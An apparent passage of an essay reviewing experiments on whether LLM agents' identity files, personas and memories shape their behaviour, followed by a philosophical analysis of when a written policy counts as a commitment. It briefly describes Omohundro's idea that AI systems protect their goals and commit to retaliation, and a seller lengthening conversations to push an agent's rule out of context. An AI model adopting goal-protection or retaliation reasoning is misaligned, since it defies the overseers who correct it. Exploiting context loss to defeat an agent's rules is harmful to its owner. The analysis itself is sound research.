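The experiment is very small. Tallam reports one run of five tasks on one model family, so changing one answer's score by one point would move an average by 0.2. The judge also saw the agent's current description, which could have influenced its scores. And the edited description was close to a direct instruction about style ("minimize caveats"), which is probably easier to follow than a general claim about character.

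It's also unclear whether the memories preserved the effect of the earlier edit or only the requests in the messages that produced them. One of those messages asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". An agent that stores this request and later gives short, decisive answers is using its memory as intended. Tallam didn't send the same messages to an agent with the original description. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the earlier edit would not have contributed to the change that remained.

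Tallam then ran a pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and automatic measures of how far each answer had moved from the original agent's. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80 on the measure based on meaning, but they can't show that an edit lingers. The memories in this pilot were 50 short technical questions and answers written in advance, so after the restoration the model's input was the original description plus these 50 items, the same as if nobody had edited the description.

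Unrelated stored text can change an agent's answers. In Tallam's pilot, GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters with the original description alone and 575 when short questions and answers were added to its input. Tallam accepts that the pilot can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from a general sensitivity to added text.

None of this changed the models' weights. If an owner restored the description and erased the memories, the model would receive its original input again, and any remaining difference in its conduct would be due to chance.

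### Taking SOUL.md away

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave coding agents a simulated body on an island with blocks, a rock and a ring, but no task. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there. They built towers, drew pictures with the blocks, and set up games of bowling and basketball. Their SOUL.md file allowed them to swear and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily."

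The researchers ran five more agents without SOUL.md and with a reduced system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness places before the conversation). They charted how many different activities each group had tried as the hours passed, but they don't claim in the main text that the file made a difference. Because they changed both texts at once, any difference would be hard to attribute to either one. This matters less if there was no difference, since then neither SOUL.md nor the full system prompt seems to have been necessary for the behaviour.

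Even identical counts would be weak evidence that the file did nothing. With 5 agents in one group and 13 in the other, a comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. The count is also coarse, because a model sorted everything the agents did into a fixed list of 25 activities, and each activity counted once however long it lasted. One agent drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive hourly sessions, while others moved between building, climbing and sport. A file could change how agents divide their time, or how often they swear, without changing this count.

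The choice of model clearly affected how the agents behaved. Over ten hours, agents running Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times the playfulness score of agents running the smaller Haiku 4.5, with another model rating their activities. If Opus 4.7 tends to explore anyway, a line in its identity file calling it curious may be accurate without changing what it does.

Removing knowledge from the agents' memories had much clearer effects. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. Its scores on three other tasks didn't change significantly. When they erased another agent's false belief that it had to build towers by throwing blocks, its towers got taller. The model couldn't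 have learned the rock trick in training, because the researchers had invented the island, but it was probably curious even without an identity file.

### Exchanging personas and memories

Agents have both an identity text and memories written while using it, and either could shape their conduct. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested how much each contributes in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They put fifty agents, all running the same Qwen3.5 model, on a simulated social network. Each agent had a fixed persona in its system prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

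The software regularly saved a complete copy of every agent, so the researchers could combine either persona with either memory and test the result without affecting the running network. Each copy did 40 tasks, which produced 105 measurements of its behaviour and personality. The researchers treated the measurements as coordinates and calculated how far each agent was from the average ordinary agent. They scaled the distances so that 0 was that average and 1 was the farthest the authoritarian agent ever got from it. The table shows the average distances, using 20 ordinary agents for the exchanges.

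| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary persona** | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| **Authoritarian persona** | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Ordinary agents score above 0 because each differs somewhat from the average. Starting from an ordinary agent, the authoritarian memory covered

$$\frac{0.604-0.187}{0.898-0.187}\approx 59\%$$

of the gap to the authoritarian agent, and the authoritarian persona covered 53%. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60%. Since the two figures add up to 112%, they can't be the shares that memory and persona contribute to the whole difference.

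The result also depends on which agent the swap starts from. Replacing the authoritarian agent's memory with an ordinary one closed 47% of the gap, and replacing its persona closed 41%. Averaged over both starting points, memory accounts for about 53% of the total difference and persona for 47%. These averages are rough, but both clearly had a large effect and neither overrode the other. Memory's effect was only slightly larger, though it was larger in 15 of the 20 pairs.

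The distance measures how far an agent moved from the average, and an agent could move far without becoming more like the authoritarian one. However, when the researchers plotted the two main dimensions of the data, the agents with exchanged personas or memories fell between the ordinary and authoritarian ones.

The memory's share probably includes some of the persona's influence. An agent with an authoritarian persona chose what to remember and how to describe it, so its notes may partly restate that persona. A persona can affect later conduct both directly and through the notes. This resembles the lasting effect Tallam was looking for, though here the memories came from the agent's own history rather than a user's requests for speed.

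All 20 pairs used the same authoritarian agent, model and simulated world. The agent's persona was also extreme, and two mildly different personas might make much less difference than two very different histories.

Alisch and colleagues also swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, left their personas in place, and restarted the network. By then the authoritarian agent had fallen silent. Without the swap, it took no actions in the next 24 hours, while the ordinary agent took 49. With the swap, the ordinary agent took none and the authoritarian agent took 4. The researchers conclude that behaviour followed the transplanted history and not the persona. The ordinary agent's silence fits this conclusion better than the authoritarian agent's 4 actions, which are far short of 49. A long record of doing nothing may also lead a model to keep doing nothing, whatever its notes contain.

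The researchers also swapped histories, and separately personas, between another pair of agents. Across both pairs, the results suggest that persona and history may affect different kinds of conduct. On a scale from 0 (the agent behaves as it did before) to 1 (it behaves like the other agent), swapping histories moved the preference for private messages over public posts to 0.93, while swapping personas moved it only to 0.13. But swapping either one moved the number of actions to 0.54.

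### The agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, an always-on agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised version of OpenClaw, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also told its user that it couldn't send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using at the time. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the harness, which had loaded Paul's persona when it started the session but not when it resumed it. In a reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 to 27,478 characters after the first turn, while the conversation history stayed intact.

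In Fraile Navarro's test, the agent failed in 37 of the 40 sessions where the harness loaded its persona only at the start, and in none of the 20 where the harness reloaded it on every turn. In the failed sessions, the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the user was talking to it, or replied with the fixed phrase meant for automated check-ins. Restoring the persona text prevented the failure in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. He had first suspected that repeated check-ins had gradually weakened the persona, but when he ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 check-ins before a person wrote to the agent, more check-ins didn't make failure more likely.

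This test removed a real identity text, but the harness also dropped the check-in instructions and the information about the chat channel, which were in the same block of text. When Fraile Navarro restored the block without an explicit line naming Discord, the agent still recovered in all ten sessions, so that line wasn't essential. The test doesn't separate the effect of the persona from that of the check-in instructions.

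The missing text also didn't always matter. In 20 sessions, the agent and a person had a conversation full of details about Paul, instead of a check-in, before the persona disappeared from the system prompt. The agent never treated Paul as someone else in those sessions. The conversation apparently preserved the persona, much as memories preserved behaviour in the exchange experiment.

In other sessions, a user might not notice that anything had changed. In 13 of the 37 affected sessions, the agent returned to normal conversation after a user corrected it. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, and the others answered as Claude, the underlying model. All 17 agents that had kept the persona text answered as Paul. These counts use categories that Fraile Navarro revised after the scorers disagreed, but the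 original categories gave nearly the same result, with 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 answering as Paul.

An agent's answer about its name isn't evidence about the rest of its conduct. An agent that calls itself Claude might handle email exactly as Paul would, and the study didn't compare their work. But in 9 of the 37 failed sessions, the user would have received no answer, because the reply was little more than the phrase for check-ins and the older delivery software would have discarded it. The experiments used only Claude Opus 4.5, and another model might keep or lose a persona more easily.

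### Agents that rewrite their own profiles

Researchers or users wrote the identity texts in all of these experiments. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents revise their own. Twenty-five agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 lived on a grid where they needed water to survive. Each had a permanent copy of its original profile and a current profile it could edit. Both profiles listed the agent's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. When an agent had gathered enough memories that it considered important, the harness sent it both profiles and a question about whether it had changed.

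Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, revised its profile five times without completing a trade and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". In a separate set of shorter runs, the researchers varied how much important memory an agent needed before it could revise its profile. Five of 25 agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, and only one did at the highest.

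Ng and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The threshold clearly affected how often agents could revise, but the study doesn't establish why the agents wrote what they did. Scarce water may have led them to reflect on their conduct. Seeing the original profile beside the current one may also have suggested that some change was expected, and training may have given the model a habit of writing about honesty. The researchers propose running agents without any persona and hiding the original profile during reflection. If agents without a persona wrote the same boundaries, the model's training would be a more likely source than the personas.

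These tests would help explain the revisions, but they wouldn't show whether the revisions changed anything. Researchers can't simply compare the agents that revised their profiles with those that didn't, because an agent had to survive long enough to revise. They could instead copy the simulation at the moment an agent adds a boundary. One copy would keep the new line, another would restore the old profile, and a third would have an unrelated line of similar length instead. The copies would otherwise start out identical, and no memory in any of them could mention the new boundary.

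For the agent that promised not to rationalise inaction, the obvious measure is how often it chooses to wait, one of the eight actions available in the simulation. If it waits less with the new line than with either alternative over many repetitions, the line has changed its conduct. Ng and colleagues built the simulation so they could replay recorded actions, which should make such copies practical. They also recommend testing the agents outside the simulation, since a boundary written in a desert story may not influence other work.

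### What each study changed and what it held fixed

The studies used different edits and different measures, so their numbers can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Text that changed | What the researchers measured | Were memories held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam, main experiment | Self-description edited, then restored | A model's scores for five written answers | Yes, when restoring the description is compared with leaving the edit in place |
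| Cloos and colleagues, SOUL.md test | SOUL.md removed and system prompt reduced | Number of different activities in 30 hours | No, each agent formed its own |
| Alisch and colleagues, tests on saved copies | Persona or memory exchanged | Distance on 105 measurements | Yes, when only the persona changed |
| Fraile Navarro | Persona and related instructions dropped or restored | Who the agent said it was and whether it recognised its user | The conversation history stayed in place |
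| Ng and colleagues | Agents revised their own profiles | Changes in the profiles | No |

An experiment that holds an agent's memories fixed isolates the direct effect of its identity text, while one that lets them develop also includes the text's effect through the notes the agent later writes. An owner deciding what to put in SOUL.md for the next year needs to know the combined effect, and someone undoing a bad edit needs to know how much of it is now in the notes. Tallam's main experiment is the only one that tried to follow an edit through both stages, but it included messages asking for speed, which leave that part of the result uncertain.

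The clearest effects came from texts that specified behavior the model wouldn't otherwise show. GPT-4.1 mini gave thorough answers until its description specified short ones, and Claude often stopped answering as Paul when the persona text was missing. These results may not apply to the identity files that agents write for themselves, because those files tend to describe a typical, well-behaved assistant, and much of their content may match what the model already does. MicroVerse is the only one of these studies in which agents wrote their own identity texts, and it didn't test whether the new lines changed what the agents did next.

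## When may a written policy be treated as a commitment?

The MicroVerse agent that wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy" seems to have made a promise. Someone who relies on that sentence, for example by giving the agent a job that needs prompt action, is treating it as a commitment. Philosophers and economists disagree about what a commitment is, and a text file could meet some of their definitions more easily than others.

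### Plans, bets and stories

Suppose a woman decides on Monday to fly to Boston on Friday. She then works out how to get to the airport, turns down a Friday meeting, and stops asking herself whether to go. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions like hers as parts of larger, unfinished plans. In his view, a desire to see Boston is only one influence on what she does, but an intention controls her conduct unless something makes her reconsider. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of his later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks rational planners must not drop a plan without a special reason, must fill in its details in time, and must make their plans fit with each other and with their beliefs. He thinks people decide in advance because deliberation takes time and they need to coordinate with others and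 with their own later actions.

On this account, the rule "refuse offers below the listed price" would be a commitment if it controlled an agent's replies and the agent didn't reopen the question whenever a buyer pushed. In a similar situation, most of the models in Wu's experiment usually abandoned a choice when a user told them to reconsider. But an agent that never reconsidered would enforce the listed price even if it contained an obvious typing error.

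Committing to something doesn't make it a good idea. In *Are Intentions Reasons*, Broome (2001) argues that people can't create a reason to do something just by intending to do it. Otherwise, deciding on a pointless act would help to justify it. In his view, intentions require consistency, so someone who intends an end must also intend the means they believe necessary. An agent could similarly be committed to a foolish rule, such as one it wrote after a random error.

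Some commitments require people to act against their interests when the time comes. The philosopher David Gauthier, quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, holds that making such a commitment is rational if the person expects their life to go better than it would with no commitment at all. They may then rule out the alternatives, even though they expect those alternatives to be better at the time. A shop that refuses a low offer may lose that sale but gain overall if buyers stop making low offers.

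The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make such commitments believable. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing a firm limit may achieve little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, more than the house is worth to him. The bet gives him a reason to refuse any price above $16,000, and he only has to show the seller that he has made it.

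Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes three broad ways to commit. People can remove the option of backing out, as a driver does by going too fast to stop. They can pass the decision to someone who will want to carry it out, or they can make backing out worse for themselves. People can also use these tactics against their own later wishes. A dieter can bet that he won't break his diet, and a smoker can go on holiday in the wilderness without cigarettes.

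A model that breaks its own written rule forfeits no money, and the text file by itself doesn't prevent it from typing any answer. In another of Schelling's examples, which is closer to an instruction file, a buyer acts for a board that has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. Schelling assumes that the buyer can't exceed this authority, but researchers have to test whether a model obeys its file.

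J. David Velleman's account comes closest to an identity file. In *The Self as Narrator*, he discusses a robot called Gilbert that narrates its own life. If Gilbert reports that it will soon go to the supply closet for fresh batteries, the memory of that report might lead it to run a routine for fetching batteries instead of one for saving energy. Velleman thinks people work similarly. A man who announces in the morning that he's now more of a runner than a pub-goer may go running that evening partly to make the announcement true. Velleman concedes that the idea of creating oneself sounds paradoxical.

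*Living as Storytelling* (2006), a blog essay on Velleman's view, distinguishes two cases that look alike from outside. Sometimes people decide what comes next in their story and then act to match it. At other times they act first and come up with a plausible story afterwards, so the story didn't cause the action. The essay treats the second case as a failure of agency. The deflationary view predicts that agents' notes also fit the second case.

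The evidence for Velleman's account is suggestive at best. In *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy* (2000), he reviews psychological experiments and calls their support indirect, because experimenters had to manipulate people to expose the motive he proposes. The evidence on models is even weaker. A model that reads "I use pnpm in this project" may make that line true by using pnpm, but it may simply be following an instruction. To show that the model acts to fit a description of itself, researchers would have to compare the effect of that line with the effect of the same description applied to somebody else.

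### Goals that an agent writes down

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicts that self-improving AI systems will, without anyone telling them to, clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. His *AGI-08 Talk*, given the same year, explains why. A capable system can change its own software, and a small mistake in a change to its goals could spoil everything it does afterwards. Its later versions will also make changes, which can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. The system therefore has a reason to state its goals explicitly and to protect the statement. Otherwise, a malicious suggestion might give an agent that loves books the goal of burning them.

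Omohundro also mentions an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. A system might add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then show the new function to its rivals. The change would work much like the bet in Schelling's example, because the system would now want to carry out a threat it would otherwise prefer to abandon.

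Part of Omohundro's argument relies on a theorem from economics. In his summary, an agent must behave as if it maximises some utility function, or others can exploit it. The theorem doesn't require that function to exist inside the agent, so a function that matches the agent's choices may only describe them. Omohundro also needs the claim that a self-improving system would build itself around an explicit function and consult it when choosing. In such a system, changing the function would change what the system does.

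A line in SOUL.md has much less control over an agent's choices than the goals Omohundro describes, because the model's weights and the rest of its input also influence those choices. To work like those goals, a written policy would have to guide both the agent's actions and later revisions of the policy. If an agent keeps updating its identity file to match its recent behaviour, its behaviour determines its stated goals instead. Hale, the MicroVerse agent that came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception", may have been doing this. Omohundro's argument is also about sufficiently powerful systems that reason about their own future changes, so it is little help in predicting how today's agents treat their files.

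Tallam suggests that self-descriptions can already work like constitutions in some agents. An agent that loads an edited description of itself may act differently at once, whereas people may describe themselves as different long before they change, if they ever do. But Tallam also thinks a model's training often outweighs such edits, which is why a few lines of text don't usually override its safety training. We therefore have to measure how far a particular line acts as a constitution.

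### How far changed intentions change people

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades. According to McDermott (2016), a 2002 review by Paschal Sheeran found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they do. A correlation that strong could arise even if intentions had no influence, since people may intend to do what they already do out of habit. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that had randomly assigned people either to a control group or to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions. They then compared how the two groups later behaved.

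They measured both changes as an effect size, $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals typically vary). Intentions rose by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Implementation Intentions* that intentions influence behaviour, but less than the correlational studies had suggested.

That conclusion may be too gloomy, because a correlation of 0.53 and an effect size of 0.36 are on different scales. If the whole correlation came from intentions causing behaviour, then in a simple linear model a shift of 0.66 in intention should change behaviour by about

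$$0.53 \times 0.66 \approx 0.35$$

which is almost exactly what the experiments found. The match could be partly a coincidence. The two reviews covered different studies, and some treatments may have changed behaviour by another route, such as teaching a skill. McDermott also notes that a 2012 meta-analysis by Ryan Rhodes and colleagues contrasts with the 2006 result. It covered physical activity, and there the effect on behaviour was weaker.

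*The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later article by Sheeran and Webb, rightly warns that how well something predicts behaviour doesn't establish how much changing it would change behaviour.

Plans that name a situation seem to help people carry out their intentions. Peter Gollwitzer called these plans implementation intentions, and they take the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X". In an example from *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015), someone who wants to finish a writing project plans to continue with the manuscript whenever they sit down at the computer. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan links a cue to a response, so the situation prompts the action and the person doesn't have to decide again.

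Gollwitzer and Sheeran's meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), found an effect size of 0.65 on goal achievement across 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74% of people who had only the goal. Gollwitzer later gave the figure as 0.61. A review of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form and when people rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

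That last finding limits what the human evidence can show about binding oneself. A plan can help a great deal when someone wants to write but keeps forgetting to start, but that doesn't show it would hold back someone who badly wants to do something else. If-then plans may also work differently in agents, because people carry the link between cue and response in memory, while an agent in a new session has the rule only if the harness loads it. None of the agent experiments described so far compared if-then rules with other rules.

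These results also suggest that an agent shouldn't have to follow its rule every time for the rule to count as a commitment. People's intentions count as commitments even though people often fail to act on them.

### Four conditions

A written policy can reasonably count as the agent's commitment if it meets four conditions:

- The policy is in the model's input when the relevant choice arises.
- Its content changes the choice, in the direction that a reader would expect from the words.
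- It does so even when the agent's default disposition pulls the other way.
- The effect lasts across sessions and across different wordings of the same policy.

Loading is the easiest condition to check, but the loading rate should cover only sessions where the choice arose. Suppose compaction drops a file-deletion rule only in very long sessions, and agents mostly delete files in those sessions. The rule could then be present in 95% of all sessions but missing from half of those where an agent decides whether to delete files.

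A rule can also affect an agent's choices after it is no longer in the input. An agent might read "get approval before deleting", add an approval step to its task list, and then lose the rule but keep the list when its context is compacted. So text that the rule produced should also satisfy the condition. But having the right text in the input isn't enough. Tallam cites work by Schneider and colleagues, who observe that an agent may contain the right memories and verbal commitments without their working together when it acts.

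The condition on content excludes text that has its effect whatever it says. ReasoningBank's lessons would fail this condition, because the agent did about as well when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with symbols. The condition also excludes text that makes the choice it prescribes less likely. When a directive already gave a reason, adding the right record's number made Claude Opus 5 far less likely to check that record, so nobody could have used the longer directive to commit the model to checking it.

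If a rule affects an agent only because it appears under the heading "Rules", it can't commit the agent to refusing low offers instead of high ones, since either rule would have the same effect. It can still satisfy an owner who only wants the agent to be more careful with files, if any paragraph under that heading produces that care.

The condition about defaults is the most contentious. People often promise to do what they would have done anyway, and these are still promises. The woman who promised to visit her uncle was committed to going even if she also wanted the bread. But her promise would presumably have influenced her if the bakery had closed. Likewise, a policy can meet the condition even if the agent's default usually agrees with the rule, as long as the rule influences what the agent does when the two conflict.

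A researcher can look for cases where a rule changes the agent's choice by making the forbidden option more tempting. To test a rule against accepting bad offers, the buyer might be rude, claim an emergency, or write just before a sales deadline. If the agent accepts bad offers under pressure without the rule and refuses them with it, the rule passes. If the agent refuses them without the rule under any amount of pressure, the rule remains untested, which is different from failing. Devstral-small failed a test of this kind because it mostly kept to its usual order when Liu and colleagues changed the order in its plan.

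Loading the same policy file in every session doesn't show that the policy lasts, because the tasks change and the agent's notes accumulate. Old notes may counteract a new rule, as the agent's memories may have done when Tallam restored the agent's original self-description. A test should therefore repeat the choice in sessions with different histories. No test can cover every future session, so a careful claim would name the model version and the kinds of task it covers.

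The wording of a policy matters because agents may edit the files that contain it. Opus 5 usually disregarded a reason in one wording but always followed it in another that most people would read as equivalent. If a policy works only in one exact wording, it may stop working when the agent tidies the file, even if the agent didn't mean to abandon it. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons can lose important details when a model keeps rewriting them.

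Human commitments have a similar weakness. Schelling describes how a negotiator can undo an opponent's commitment by making its terms unclear, for example by showing that "productivity" is ambiguous. He thinks convincing commitments usually rest on a principle, because it's hard to believe a union would strike for a wage of exactly $2.0714 rather than accept $2.0244. We don't yet know whether a principle also makes a model's rule more durable. Reasons worked better than record numbers for some of the models Nakayashiki tested, but each test covered a single decision.

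None of the agent experiments described so far tested a single self-written policy against all four conditions. Even if a rule is effective, its author can delete it, just as Schelling's seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet.

### Two agents and bad offers

In this invented example, two agents buy supplies for different companies, and both have the rule "never accept an offer above the market price" in their files. Agent A accepts 80% of overpriced offers when its rule isn't loaded and 10% when it is. The harness loads the rule in 90% of A's sessions. Agent B accepts 5% of overpriced offers with or without its rule.

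| Share of bad offers accepted | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule loaded | 10% | 5% |
| Rule missing | 80% | 5% |
| In ordinary use | 17% | 5% |

If there is one bad offer per session, A's rate in ordinary use is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.09 + 0.08 = 17\%$$

B is much more reliable, but its rule changes nothing, whereas A's rule lowers A's rate from 80% to 17%. Someone who compared each agent's record with its file would probably conclude that B took its rule more seriously.

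Nearly half of A's mistakes, 8 of the 17 points, come from the few sessions where the rule didn't load. Loading the rule every time would lower the rate to 10%, while making it twice as effective when it loads would lower the rate only to 12.5%. A's owner should therefore fix the harness before rewriting the rule.

An average of 17% could also understate the risk because it assumes that bad offers are equally likely whether or not the rule has loaded. A seller who discovered that very long conversations push A's rule out of the context window could prolong the conversation and face an agent that accepts 80% of bad offers. Sellers can also keep trying. Over ten independent sessions with one bad offer each, the chance of accepting at least one is about 84% for A and 40% for B.

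### What different people need from the policy

A supplier deciding how to bargain with these agents may need only a good prediction of what they will do. *Living as Storytelling* quotes Velleman's remark that people can't interact socially with someone unless they find that person's behaviour predictable and intelligible. B is more predictable than A to anyone who has seen its record, and the supplier doesn't need to know whether B refuses because of its rule or its training. If sellers know that B nearly always refuses bad offers, they have little reason to make them. B therefore gets the benefit Schelling's buyer wanted from his bet without needing a rule that affects its choices.

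The supplier still needs the record, because B's file alone would have been a poor basis for the prediction when A's file contains the same sentence. A record becomes less useful when circumstances change, and it then helps to know what caused the behaviour. If B's company replaces its model, a supplier who knows that training produced the refusals has a reason to distrust the old record, while one who thinks the rule produced them may feel safe because the file hasn't changed.

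An agent can follow a written policy reliably without being committed to it. The policy is a commitment only if the agent or its owner, by adopting it, changes what the agent does later. A's rule meets this condition, even though A still breaks it in 17% of sessions. B's rule does not, because B would behave the same way without it. Commitment also carries a risk, since A behaves much worse if someone tampers with its file or the harness stops loading it, while B behaves as before.

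B's owner may still have good reason to keep the rule, because a rule that is idle now could become useful if the agent's dispositions change. Suppose an update to the model raises B's default rate to 80%. B will then accept 17% of bad offers if its rule loads as often and works as well as A's, but 80% if the rule has no effect. Before the update, B accepts 5% in both cases and its file is the same, so the owner can't tell from either one whether the rule would work.

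The owner therefore has to test the rule before needing it. Reversing the rule would show whether the text can make B less likely to refuse, but not whether it could stop B from taking offers it would otherwise accept. A closer test is to train a copy of B to accept bad offers, then add the rule. The owner could also give the rule to another model that already accepts them, though that model might respond to rules differently.

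The commitment may also depend on the harness, which controls what text the model receives. Fraile Navarro's agent kept its identity as Paul when the harness reloaded the persona on every turn, with no change to the model. By the same logic, A's policy of refusing bad offers belongs jointly to a model that mostly follows the rule and a harness that mostly loads it, so replacing either could end the policy.

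This view fits Schelling's account well. For him, a buyer can commit by giving up control over the decision, so a harness that blocks payments above a set price would count as a commitment, even if the model tried to make such a payment. The view fits Bratman's account less well, because for him an intention has to shape how someone reasons about what to do, and the block works whatever the model's reasoning was. The block might be better described as the company's commitment, since the company decides whether to keep it. A supplier who wants to rely on it should ask who can change the model, the file and the software, and whether the company would announce a change.
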